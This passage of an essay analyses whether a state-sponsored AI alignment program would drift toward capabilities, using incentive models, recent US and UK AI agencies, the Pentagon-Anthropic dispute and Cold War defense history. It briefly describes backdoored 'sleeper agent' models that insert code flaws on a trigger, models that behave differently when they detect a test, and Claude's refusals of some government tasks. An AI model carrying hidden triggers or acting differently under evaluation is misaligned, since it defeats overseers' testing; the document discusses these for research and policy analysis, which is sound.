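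*Safetywashing* used models from 2024 and earlier, and later studies have more mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models tend to use dangerous tools and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. Three of the tests ranked the same 18 models differently, and their scores had no detectable association with how well models completed ordinary tasks after adjusting for general knowledge. In another comparison, two safety tests seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the trade-off disappeared across 18 models.

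So newer tests may be less tied to capability than many older ones, but this doesn't make them good measures of safety. On one of the four tests, a program that answered "unsafe" every time beat five of the 21 models that gave valid results.

### Safer systems may reach users sooner

Even an alignment method that adds nothing to a model's capabilities can lead developers to deploy more capable models. Drivers may go faster in a car with better brakes, an effect economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may have had this effect by making companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

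*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model in which competing developers choose between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a curve showing the best performance a developer can get at each level of safety. An alignment breakthrough moves the curve, so that a system with the same performance becomes safer. But developers can also use the breakthrough to get more performance at the old level of risk, and competition pushes them to do so. In some cases this cancels the whole safety benefit.

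A simpler model with one developer, from *Notes on risk compensation*, shows the arithmetic. Let S be the amount of safety work that others have done and C the capability the developer chooses to deploy. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and survival is worth C + k, where k is the value of a world without the new system. The developer therefore maximizes

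e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

and the best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. Now add the performance boundary from Trager and colleagues' model, a level beyond which more capability is impractical, and set it at C = 4.

| Safety work, S | C if k = 0 | Chance of survival | C if k = 1 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 37% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 4 | 37% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 4 | 61% | 4 | 61% |
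| 16 | 4 | 78% | 4 | 78% |

When k is 0, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 doesn't help, because the developer doubles capability too. If capability (C) had stayed at 2, the chance of survival would have risen from 37% to 61%. When k is 1, the same increase in safety work makes things worse, because a developer who was holding back now holds back less. Safety work helps only once the developer has reached the boundary and can't add more capability.

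The numbers depend heavily on the formula for survival. Modeling Cooperation argues that a safety improvement is very unlikely to increase total risk in practice, because its model produces such an increase only under restrictive assumptions. It acknowledges that the model ignores the chance that alignment research itself moves the performance boundary. Such a spillover would lead to more risk compensation.

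In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Alignment research that lowers the risk could therefore remove a reason to slow down. However, the experiment's participants didn't face a real catastrophe, and the model leaves out governments.

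A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objected that developers weren't holding back much, so safer methods would simply make them safer. The author agreed that this was mostly true at the time, but expected it to change as systems became more dangerous. The commenter also pointed out that much safety research gives people a shared picture of the risks, which may stop the most optimistic developer from going ahead. On this view, a program should value tests that reveal danger at least as much as methods that reduce it.

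Risk compensation can work the other way too. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that if each extra gain in usefulness is worth less than the last, capability research can make a reasonable developer willing to give up more usefulness for safety. It adds that this kind of model works badly where politics, rather than lost usefulness, determines which safety measures are possible.

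In a government program, the sponsor would make the choice that the developer makes in the model. A sponsor that expects a rival to build the same system anyway sees little value in waiting, so its k is close to zero. In the example, it would accept a 63% chance of catastrophe at both of the lower levels of safety work, and only a much larger advance in alignment would reduce that risk.

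## What national-security sponsors reward

A sponsor can push an alignment program towards capabilities work without ordering it to, by praising and funding whatever results it can see most easily. The director may then move staff towards those results while still caring about alignment. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a paper on how employers should reward people who have several tasks. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity.

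### A director with 100 researchers

Suppose a director divides 100 researchers between capability work (c) and alignment work (a). Both have diminishing returns, so the results grow with the square root of the number of researchers. The director cares about alignment and gives its results a weight of 1. The sponsor wants both kinds of work but can measure only capability, which it rewards with money and praise that are worth b to the director for each unit of results. The director then maximizes

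b√c + √a, where c + a = 100

and the best division is c ÷ a = b².

| Reward for capability, b | Researchers on capability | Researchers on alignment | Alignment results, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 71% |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 45% |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 32% |

The director cares as much about alignment in the last row as in the first, so replacing the director with someone equally committed would change nothing.

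To restore an even split when b is 2, the sponsor could reward alignment results too. If it adds a reward s for each unit, the division becomes

c ÷ a = (b ÷ (1 + s))²

and s = 1 is enough. But this needs a good test of alignment. Many older safety tests gave higher scores to more capable models, as Ren and colleagues found. Suppose that half of the score on the sponsor's test comes from alignment results and half from capability results. Rewarding the score at s = 1 still leaves 74 researchers on capability, and raising s to 10 leaves 58. No reward for that test, however large, ever gets half of the staff onto alignment.

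The sponsor could instead cut b from 2 to 1, which restores the even split without any test. Holmström and Milgrom's general model, in which total effort can vary, gives a rule for how strong the reward should be. If the sponsor can measure capability work perfectly and alignment work not at all, the best reward for an extra unit of capability work is

B(capability) − k × B(alignment)

where each B is the value to the sponsor of one more unit of that work, and k is the amount of alignment work that each extra unit of capability work displaces. If the two are equally valuable and k is 1, the best reward is zero, and the sponsor should give the program a steady budget that doesn't depend on results. If alignment is worth three times as much and k is 0.5, the reward is negative, so the sponsor should penalize capability work.

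They also suggest giving easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A government could do this by keeping capabilities work in another agency with its own director and budget. The two agencies would still compete for money from the same legislature, though, and the capabilities agency would have better demonstrations to show it.

The argument so far assumes a sponsor who wants alignment but can't measure it. A sponsor who mainly wants capability would reward capability even if a perfect alignment test existed. What governments announce, fund and punish gives some idea of which kind of sponsor an alignment program would get.

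### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force is the most obvious place in the US government for a large new AI program to start. President Trump, who calls AI "super intelligence", announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump wants the force to keep America ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives.

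AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes Clayton telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." He added that being first would make it easier to deal with the risks. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, he thinks k is negative, meaning that work on capability produces safety instead of displacing it. Someone who believes this will reward capability because he cares about safety.

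He could be partly right, since some alignment research needs strong models. But a lead helps only if someone is willing to use it for safety work, and Clayton has already rejected a pause. Being first is also easy to measure. Officials can compare American and Chinese models on a benchmark, but they have no similar way to rank them on alignment.

Other agencies have adopted the same priority. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department group that will coordinate prosecutions and serve as the department's contact with the force. The memorandum creating the group begins from the president's directive that America continue to lead the world in AI.

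The force is also interested in safety. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes Clayton comparing AI to aviation, where he says the government promoted both the industry and safety. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control at its first meeting, in mid-October. Model control is close to alignment. The president's science council will write the report with help from Nobel laureates, and Michael will set up a system for reporting incidents.

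Scott Kupor, the force's vice chair, has also said the government won't simply wait for companies to report that their products are safe. In the same interview, which MeriTalk covered, he said the goal was to keep winning and do so responsibly. He argued against slowing AI development because rivals would keep developing theirs.

The force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. No report had come to light by early December. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Journal's account of the charter, says the force will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", which makes its first report less likely to lead to a large new program. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that the force won't run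 a research laboratory.

The force never had an alignment program, so it isn't an example of one drifting into capabilities work. But we can still learn about the likely sponsor from it. If the force started an alignment program, the director would answer to an intelligence chief who regards leadership in AI as a safety measure, and a stronger model would be the easiest success to show him.

### What the Genesis Mission pays for

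The Genesis Mission shows how much the government is willing to spend. Stan reports that agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications to share the mission's $5 billion. The average project gets about $18 million, roughly 30 times the average grant from Britain's Alignment Project.

Nobody appears to have published how much of this money concerns safety. The official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes Genesis as a science program that unites 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories. It opens by stating that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win. Some projects may well produce methods for checking what AI systems do, since chemists also want to know whether a model's answer is reliable. If 1% of the $5 billion went to safety, that would be $50 million, more than the funding for the whole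 Alignment Project, but the true share could be higher or close to zero.

Genesis is weak evidence of drift. The government founded it to make AI more useful to scientists, and it is doing that. The Energy Department, which leads Genesis, runs the nuclear weapons laboratories but isn't purely a security agency. The department also does some work on AI risk outside Genesis, for example at Edmon Begoli's center at Oak Ridge. Genesis does show that the government can find billions of dollars for AI research without outsiders being able to tell whether any of it goes to safety.

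### The American testing center

A small Commerce Department center has the closest thing to a federal mandate for AI safety. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that when the administration renamed the center in 2025, it also refocused the center on innovation over safety. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said then that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation and censorship for too long. He kept the center's work on testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but told it to resist foreign regulation of American technology. The 2026 name, by contrast, follows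 an order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official writing.

The center has since had trouble doing its job. In April, the administration removed its director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Dir.bg's *Поредният AI ръководител на администрацията на Тръмп подаде оставка*, a Bulgarian report drawing on American coverage, notes that the White House left the center out of Gold Eagle, its new program for finding security flaws in AI systems. By then, the center had published several studies of Chinese models, which gave few details of its methods.

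By August, Congress was asking why the center had stopped publishing its safety reports. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

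The center could use more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and the Genesis Mission's $5 billion would fund it for 500 years at that rate. But Congress gave it about as much in 2024, under Biden, so both administrations have spent little on it, and there is no sign that anyone moved its money into capabilities.

The center's decline also differs from what critics of a crash program predict, since nothing suggests that it has begun training frontier models. Its sponsor narrowed its mission, removed a director and perhaps brought it closer to the White House, but none of this made any AI system more capable. For an alignment program, this kind of decline may be more likely than conversion into a capabilities program, because a sponsor who loses interest can leave the program small, silent and without a permanent director, which costs much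 less than converting it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models, but the company refused to permit mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let him keep its models out of defense systems and contract work.

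He did this under two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the court's majority thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry that a defense system might fail because Anthropic had trained its restrictions into the model. Claude had already declined some tasks from government users. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and never meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

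The majority's argument has weak points. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later fixed the problems behind those refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after delivery. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The case isn't over. In November the administration asked the full court not to rehear it, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing.

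The definition of alignment as doing what "developers or users" intend is ambiguous when the two disagree, which is unusual but happened in this dispute. A Claude model that refused to help with mass surveillance would be doing what its developer intended and disobeying its user. An alignment researcher might count the refusal as a success, while the Pentagon would count it as a malfunction. Emil Michael, who oversees the Pentagon's AI office and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, said after the ruling that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command". His view of what counts as a malfunction could shape how a government alignment program defines success.

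This is the best current evidence for drift by redefinition, but it is indirect, because the dispute was about the terms of a purchase and no research program changed its goals. The Pentagon's position is partly reasonable. A commander can't rely on a system that may stop mid-operation for reasons its supplier chose, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how soldiers use weapons. According to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, Anthropic said that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so both sides were appealing to reliability.

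The Pentagon may have made safety work less attractive to companies, whatever it intended. In October, 17 former national-security officials asked the full court to reconsider. They argue that no company can promise to develop AI safely if the Pentagon can blacklist companies for any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. One of them, Avril Haines, used to hold Clayton's job as director of national intelligence. The best-known signers served under Democratic presidents, so the brief may reflect party views as much as views within the security agencies. Still, not everyone with a long career in national security wants AI companies to remove their limits.

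### Security agencies that pay for safety research

Security agencies have also paid for research that alignment researchers would recognize as related to their own. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. Researchers had shown that a few stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier read it as a different sign. DARPA paid for defenses against such tricks and for free software that lets others test those defenses.

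IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, began a program on backdoors, called TrojAI, in the same year. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what an attacker trained it to do. Teams in TrojAI received batches of trained models, about half of them backdoored, and had to estimate the probability that each one had a backdoor. The government's testers scored these estimates with log loss, which is also used to measure a language model's predictions.

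Backdoors matter for alignment because a deceptive model might also behave well until it found an opportunity to misbehave. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behavior. A method that reliably found such triggers could help catch a model that had learned on its own to deceive, although that model might not have a simple trigger.

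These programs are evidence against the claim that security sponsors want only capability. They also fit the multitask model fairly well. Both agencies chose problems that involve an enemy, which soldiers and spies understand, and that had a score showing whether a team was improving. It is much harder to score whether a very capable model has acquired goals its developers never intended. A security sponsor might therefore generously fund the parts of alignment that look like defense against an attacker and neglect the rest.

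Armed forces also have their own reasons to want dependable systems. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes how Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment, will adopt AI. The command wants measures of trustworthiness, tells its staff to follow the Pentagon's 2021 guidance on responsible AI, and must meet the criteria for each phase of its plan before it starts the next. The plan is an ordinary bureaucratic document, so it is more convincing evidence of what officers want than a speech about safety would be.

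The usual military way of establishing reliability is to test equipment many times. If a system goes through 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%, because a system that failed that often would pass all of them only about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Estimating a system's reliability from trials assumes that it behaves in tests as it will in use. A jet engine can't detect that it is on a test stand, but a capable model might detect that it is in a trial and behave differently. In that case, 1,000 clean trials wouldn't justify an officer's confidence in the system. The military's desire for reliability gives it a reason to support an alignment program, but the program would have to persuade its sponsor that the usual tests aren't enough.

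### Britain's move from capability to safety

In Britain, a state body moved away from capabilities. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, partly to give the country its own "sovereign" AI capabilities and partly to promote safe and reliable use of AI. Two months later it appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it, an investor who had just published an essay calling for the race towards "God-like AI" to slow down. By September the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting researchers to study the risks of advanced models. In November it became the AI Safety Institute.

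This documented change of mission was from capabilities to alignment, the opposite of what critics predict. It suggests that the choice of leader matters, and that a sponsor who initially wants capabilities can change its mind within months.

The case is a limited model for a crash program, however. The taskforce answered to the science ministry, not to a defense or intelligence agency. It also had too little money to do much else, since its whole budget was well below the $200 million that Hammond gave as an upper estimate of GPT-4's training cost. A program with $5 billion a year couldn't count on a small budget to keep it out of capabilities work. Britain also kept pursuing sovereign capabilities. In 2025 the government promised up to £500 million for a separate Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. This split seems consistent with Holmström and Milgrom's analysis,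 since a different body now does the work whose results are easier to show.

The institute changed its name again in February 2025, to the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Hogarth said security had been the focus from the start. Five months later the institute opened the Alignment Project, although people had reasonably feared that "security" would crowd out alignment.

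### New names and new missions

In November 2026, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was to use super intelligence to secure "decisive military superiority", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The office's programs and contracts continue as before, so the new name doesn't seem to mark a turn towards building superintelligence. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) also reports that guidance to the Marine Corps on the new terminology leaves the rules on security and responsible use unchanged.

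| Body | New name | Did its mission change? |
|---|---|---|
| British taskforce, 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Yes, from sovereign capability to safety |
| British institute, 2025 | AI Security Institute | Partly: bias went, crime came in, alignment stayed |
| US center, 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, towards innovation and away from safety |
| US center, 2026 | CAISSI | Not through the name, though its reporting line apparently changed |
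| Pentagon AI office, 2026 | Super Intelligence Office | No |

Governments can change an AI body's purpose within two years of founding it. But none of the bodies in the table was an alignment program that went on to build frontier models, so the table can't confirm or refute the main prediction. The American center had no powerful model of its own for a sponsor to want, and the British one has kept its alignment work under a sponsor that isn't trying to win a race.

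### Shanghai's 45-degree line

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is backed by the Chinese state, tries to advance safety and capability together. It builds its own large models, including the InternLM series. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed the AI-45° Law in 2024 and developed it with three colleagues in *Towards AI-45° Law* later that year. They want AI to follow the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability, so that each gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. Zhou thinks today's AI is well below that line. He accepts short-term deviations, but thinks that staying above the line for long would hold back technology and industry.

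The laboratory has tried to put this into practice. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that it trained for safety and reasoning together, starting from an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. By the laboratory's own figures, the new model scored about 47% better on average on safety tests without losing general ability. More capable models score higher on some safety tests, but the work still strongly suggests that the laboratory has some interest in safety.

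One attraction of the law as a rule for sponsors is that it would discourage putting capability ahead of alignment. If a sponsor scored the imaginary director of 100 researchers by whichever result was lower, capability or alignment, the director would split the staff evenly, because extra capability would not raise the score until alignment caught up.

The angle depends on the scales used to measure capability and safety. A model that scores 60 for capability and 30 for safety sits at about 27 degrees. Doubling the safety scale raises its safety score to 60 and moves the same model to 45 degrees. A laboratory under pressure could therefore meet a required angle by choosing a generous safety test, and a sponsor who wanted a stronger model would have little reason to object.

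Shanghai AI Laboratory shows that a state competing for AI leadership may still pay for safety work, at least when the same laboratory also delivers capable models. But the laboratory was civilian and worked on capabilities from the start, so it can't show whether an alignment program would keep its purpose under a military sponsor. Zhou objects to keeping safety ahead of capability for long. This suggests that if a program delivered only safety, a sponsor who followed his rule would eventually ask it to let capability catch up.

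## What the history of defense research shows

Landau-Taylor's prediction rests on the claim that the US government has spent a century turning every powerful new technology to military use. People who repeat this claim tend to treat it as common knowledge. Historians have documented that some defense programs changed their purpose, but there are fewer good examples than the claim suggests, and the most famous example is not a very good one.

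### The Manhattan Project after the German threat faded

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had persuaded himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop the Germans from using one. In a 1985 essay, quoted in the blog post *leaving manhatten project* (2005), he recalled that he never envisaged using the bomb, even against Germany.

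In *Rotblat Account*, a longer extract from the same essay, Rotblat describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat was writing forty years later and admits he doesn't have the exact words. But the story is believable, because Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis.

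By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist who left on moral grounds at that point. Those who stayed most often told him they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

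Rotblat's departure also warned nobody. When James Chadwick, who led the British team, passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed him a file that accused Rotblat of spying. The chief later conceded that the file was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat keep his reasons to himself. Rotblat agreed to tell people that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Resignations from a secret alignment program might likewise fail to alert even close colleagues if the program went wrong. They may therefore be a less reliable warning to the public than people sometimes hope.

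Those who stayed did object later. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written that June at the project's Chicago laboratory, argued that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so fast. It urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, on a desert or a barren island, before any use against Japan. It also answered the argument that Congress would expect a return on its money. The report argued that the country had large stocks of poison gas it did not use, and that the public seemed to accept this.

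Other scientists helped to defeat the proposal. According to the official account from OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence advised that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender. The committee advising the president agreed with them on 21 June. So researchers disagreed with each other as well as with their sponsor.

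The Manhattan Project was a weapons program from the start. The reason for building the bomb shifted from deterring Germany to defeating Japan and impressing the Soviet Union, but the project was still building a bomb. In the terms used for alignment programs, this is a mild case of redefinition, because there was so little protective work to turn into weapons work.

Even the Manhattan Project's purpose changed less than it seems. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, found that Groves and other senior planners discussed a first target as early as May 1943 and favored the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. They thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was amazed when Makhijani told him this, because he had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered.

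That meeting is limited evidence, because it discussed targets only briefly at the end of a long agenda. Groves also recalled that Roosevelt asked him in December 1944 whether he could bomb Germany. But Vannevar Bush, the president's science adviser, was already writing in March 1942 about what "successful use" of the bomb could do for the war effort. Groves testified that the secretary of war had told him to produce it as early as possible to end the war. The government seems never to have shared the scientists' idea of a bomb built only to deter. Rotblat's sense that the project's purpose had changed came largely from learning what that purpose had been.

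An alignment program could start with the same misunderstanding. Its researchers might think their job was to find out whether anyone can build a powerful system safely, while officials thought it was to make one usable. Both groups would call the work alignment, so the researchers could later feel betrayed even if neither group had changed its mind.

### Why the project could not stop

Makhijani also describes domestic political pressure to justify the project. At times it used more top-priority claims on scarce materials than all other American programs combined, and members of Congress wanted to know what it was for. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, predicted that Congress wouldn't investigate the project if it succeeded, and wouldn't "investigate anything else" if it failed. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilization and soon became secretary of state, warned Roosevelt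 that failure would bring relentless criticism. Byrnes later wanted the bomb used quickly to show results.

This pressure to show results may be the most useful part of the case for thinking about a crash program, because it depends on the size of the budget rather than on the sponsor's interest in weapons. An alignment program that had spent $20 billion would also have to show Congress something. A proof that a popular training method is unsafe might be worth the money, but a strong model would be more impressive at a hearing.

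The German government decided against a large bomb program in 1942, more than two years before the Americans were sure of it. The Manhattan Project was therefore racing a rival that had already dropped out for most of the time it ran, and almost nobody changed their plans when they learned this.

### A weapons program that began as a defense

The US biological program fits the charge of drift much better. In the fall of 1941, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on biological warfare. According to the Academy's *Committees on Biological Warfare* (2001), the committee's first task was to investigate whether enemies could use biological agents against Americans, their livestock and their crops. The committee reported in February 1942 that the danger was real.

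Stimson then wrote to Roosevelt on 29 April, in a letter that a University of Oxford archive reproduces. Most of the work he described was protective: vaccines, safer water supplies and further research. He proposed giving it to a civilian agency, partly to keep the public from worrying that the War Department meant to use such weapons. But he added that "no proper defense can be prepared without a thorough study of means of offense", and that American reprisals were not out of the question.

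Roosevelt approved, and the government set up the War Research Service under George Merck, who ran the drug company Merck. The dates of later events come from the National Academy's history and a chronology at the University of Oxford.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 1942 | Roosevelt approves a civilian agency |
| January 1943 | A second committee starts advising the agency on finding and developing agents "suitable for use" |
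| March to October 1943 | The agency asks the Army's Chemical Warfare Service to take on eight projects |
| December 1943 | The agency seeks permission to have the Army produce and stockpile some agents |
| January 1944 | Stimson gives the Army responsibility for much of the weapons program |
| June 1944 | The civilian agency closes |

Within 19 months, a mainly defensive agency under civilian control was itself requesting stockpiles, so the Army didn't have to seize anything. This case shows three of the kinds of drift together: the goal widened from protection against these agents to possession of them, effort moved from protection to possession, and the Army took over much of the result. The war explains a good deal of this. So does the logic of Stimson's letter, since an agency told to study offense thoroughly will learn how to carry it out.

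The agency's stated goals were nearly the same in 1946 as in 1942, although its work had changed much more. A newspaper summary from January 1946, *Offensive-Defensive Study Of Disease Germs For Use In War*, reports that the agency still gave defense against a surprise attack as its main objective and added that the defensive measures could serve as offensive weapons if necessary.

The offensive program continued for another two decades. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a popular history of the program, dates its development from 1942 to 1969. US policy on using such weapons also loosened, according to a briefing summarized in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting*. In 1950, the policy was to use gas only in retaliation. From 1956, the United States would be prepared to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they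 made its forces more effective, if the president so decided.

According to Smith in *Memorandum From Smith (S/P) to Herter*, budget officials then worried that the research cost too much if the country did not plan to use the weapons. This sensible complaint could have led to a smaller program, but it could equally have led to firmer plans for using the weapons. Groves's project had faced a similar choice, and nobody there proposed stopping to save money.

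President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, ending the offensive program. He ordered the stocks destroyed and confined research to defense. The reversal shows that drift toward offense need not be permanent, even after 27 years. But Nixon could do this because a six-month review by the National Security Council had concluded that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage, and few governments are likely to reach that conclusion about very capable AI.

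### The biodefense projects of 2001

The United States kept a defensive program after 1969, and in 1975 it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but allows protective work. The treaty distinguishes the two largely by purpose, so the same experiment could comply with it in one laboratory and violate it in another.

In *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (4 September 2001), Miller, Engelberg and Broad disclosed secret projects that had begun under President Clinton. The projects copied the main steps a state or terrorist group would take to build a biological arsenal, so that officials could understand the threat. In one, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. Intelligence officials said the model had no fuse and could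 not have worked as a weapon.

The White House spokesman denied any drift, calling the work purely defensive and fully consistent with the treaty (RFE/RL, 2001). The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, made the same claim in a briefing (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 2001). Reporters asked her whether secrecy about the projects had anything to do with the American decision, earlier that summer, to reject a draft agreement on verifying the treaty. She said it had not, but objected that the agreement would have made biodefense very hard.

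There is no good evidence that officials intended to build an arsenal, and an honest defender needs to know what an attacker could make. Critics could reply that a foreign government would see only a rival secretly practicing the production of banned weapons. If the projects drifted from defense, they did so because the meaning of "defensive" gradually widened, but outsiders could not tell whether this had happened. Tom Dashiell, who helped run the Pentagon's biodefense effort in the 1980s, thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write a better definition of defensive research.

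Alignment researchers already face a version of this problem. *Sleeper Agents* described how models were trained to insert security flaws into code, so readers could judge the work's purpose. A military laboratory that trained the same model in secret would have, in effect, a tool for sabotaging software. Its staff might be studying deception in good faith, but outsiders would have only their word for it.

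### Strategic Computing moves to what it can count

Only one of the well-known cases is about AI. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, and over ten years it spent an extra $1 billion trying to create machine intelligence. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is a history of the program.

The program's founders disagreed about its purpose from the start. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build a broad base of technology, from chips and computer designs to AI software. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would pay only for things it could picture. The plan therefore promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national program in advanced computing, helped sell the plan.

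The plan assumed that better chips would make better software possible, and that the software would then go into the vehicle and the cockpit. In Roland and Shiman's account, this coordination largely failed because the parts advanced at different speeds, and application developers often had to use whatever was available. In the late 1980s Jack Schwartz, the new head of the computing office, cut AI research deeply because he doubted that it was ready. Money and attention shifted towards highly parallel computers, which became part of a federal program in high-performance computing.

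This was reallocation, and DARPA's own managers drove it. Strategic Computing was a military program about capability from the start, so it can't show that a safety program turns into a capabilities program. If anything, it moved away from the most ambitious AI. But it drifted from machine intelligence, which had no agreed measure, toward computer speed, which anyone could measure in calculations per second, much as Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict. That drift matters here because alignment has no agreed measure either.

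Schwartz may also have been right. Much of the AI work relied on expert systems, which used hand-written rules and had disappointed their users. Faster parallel computers eventually mattered a great deal to machine learning. A rule protecting the original AI budget would have kept money in methods that weren't working, so a departure from a founding plan may not be a loss.

### Project Vela

Project Vela is the best counterexample to the claim that defense research drifts toward weapons. It was set up to detect other countries' nuclear tests so that a treaty could ban them.

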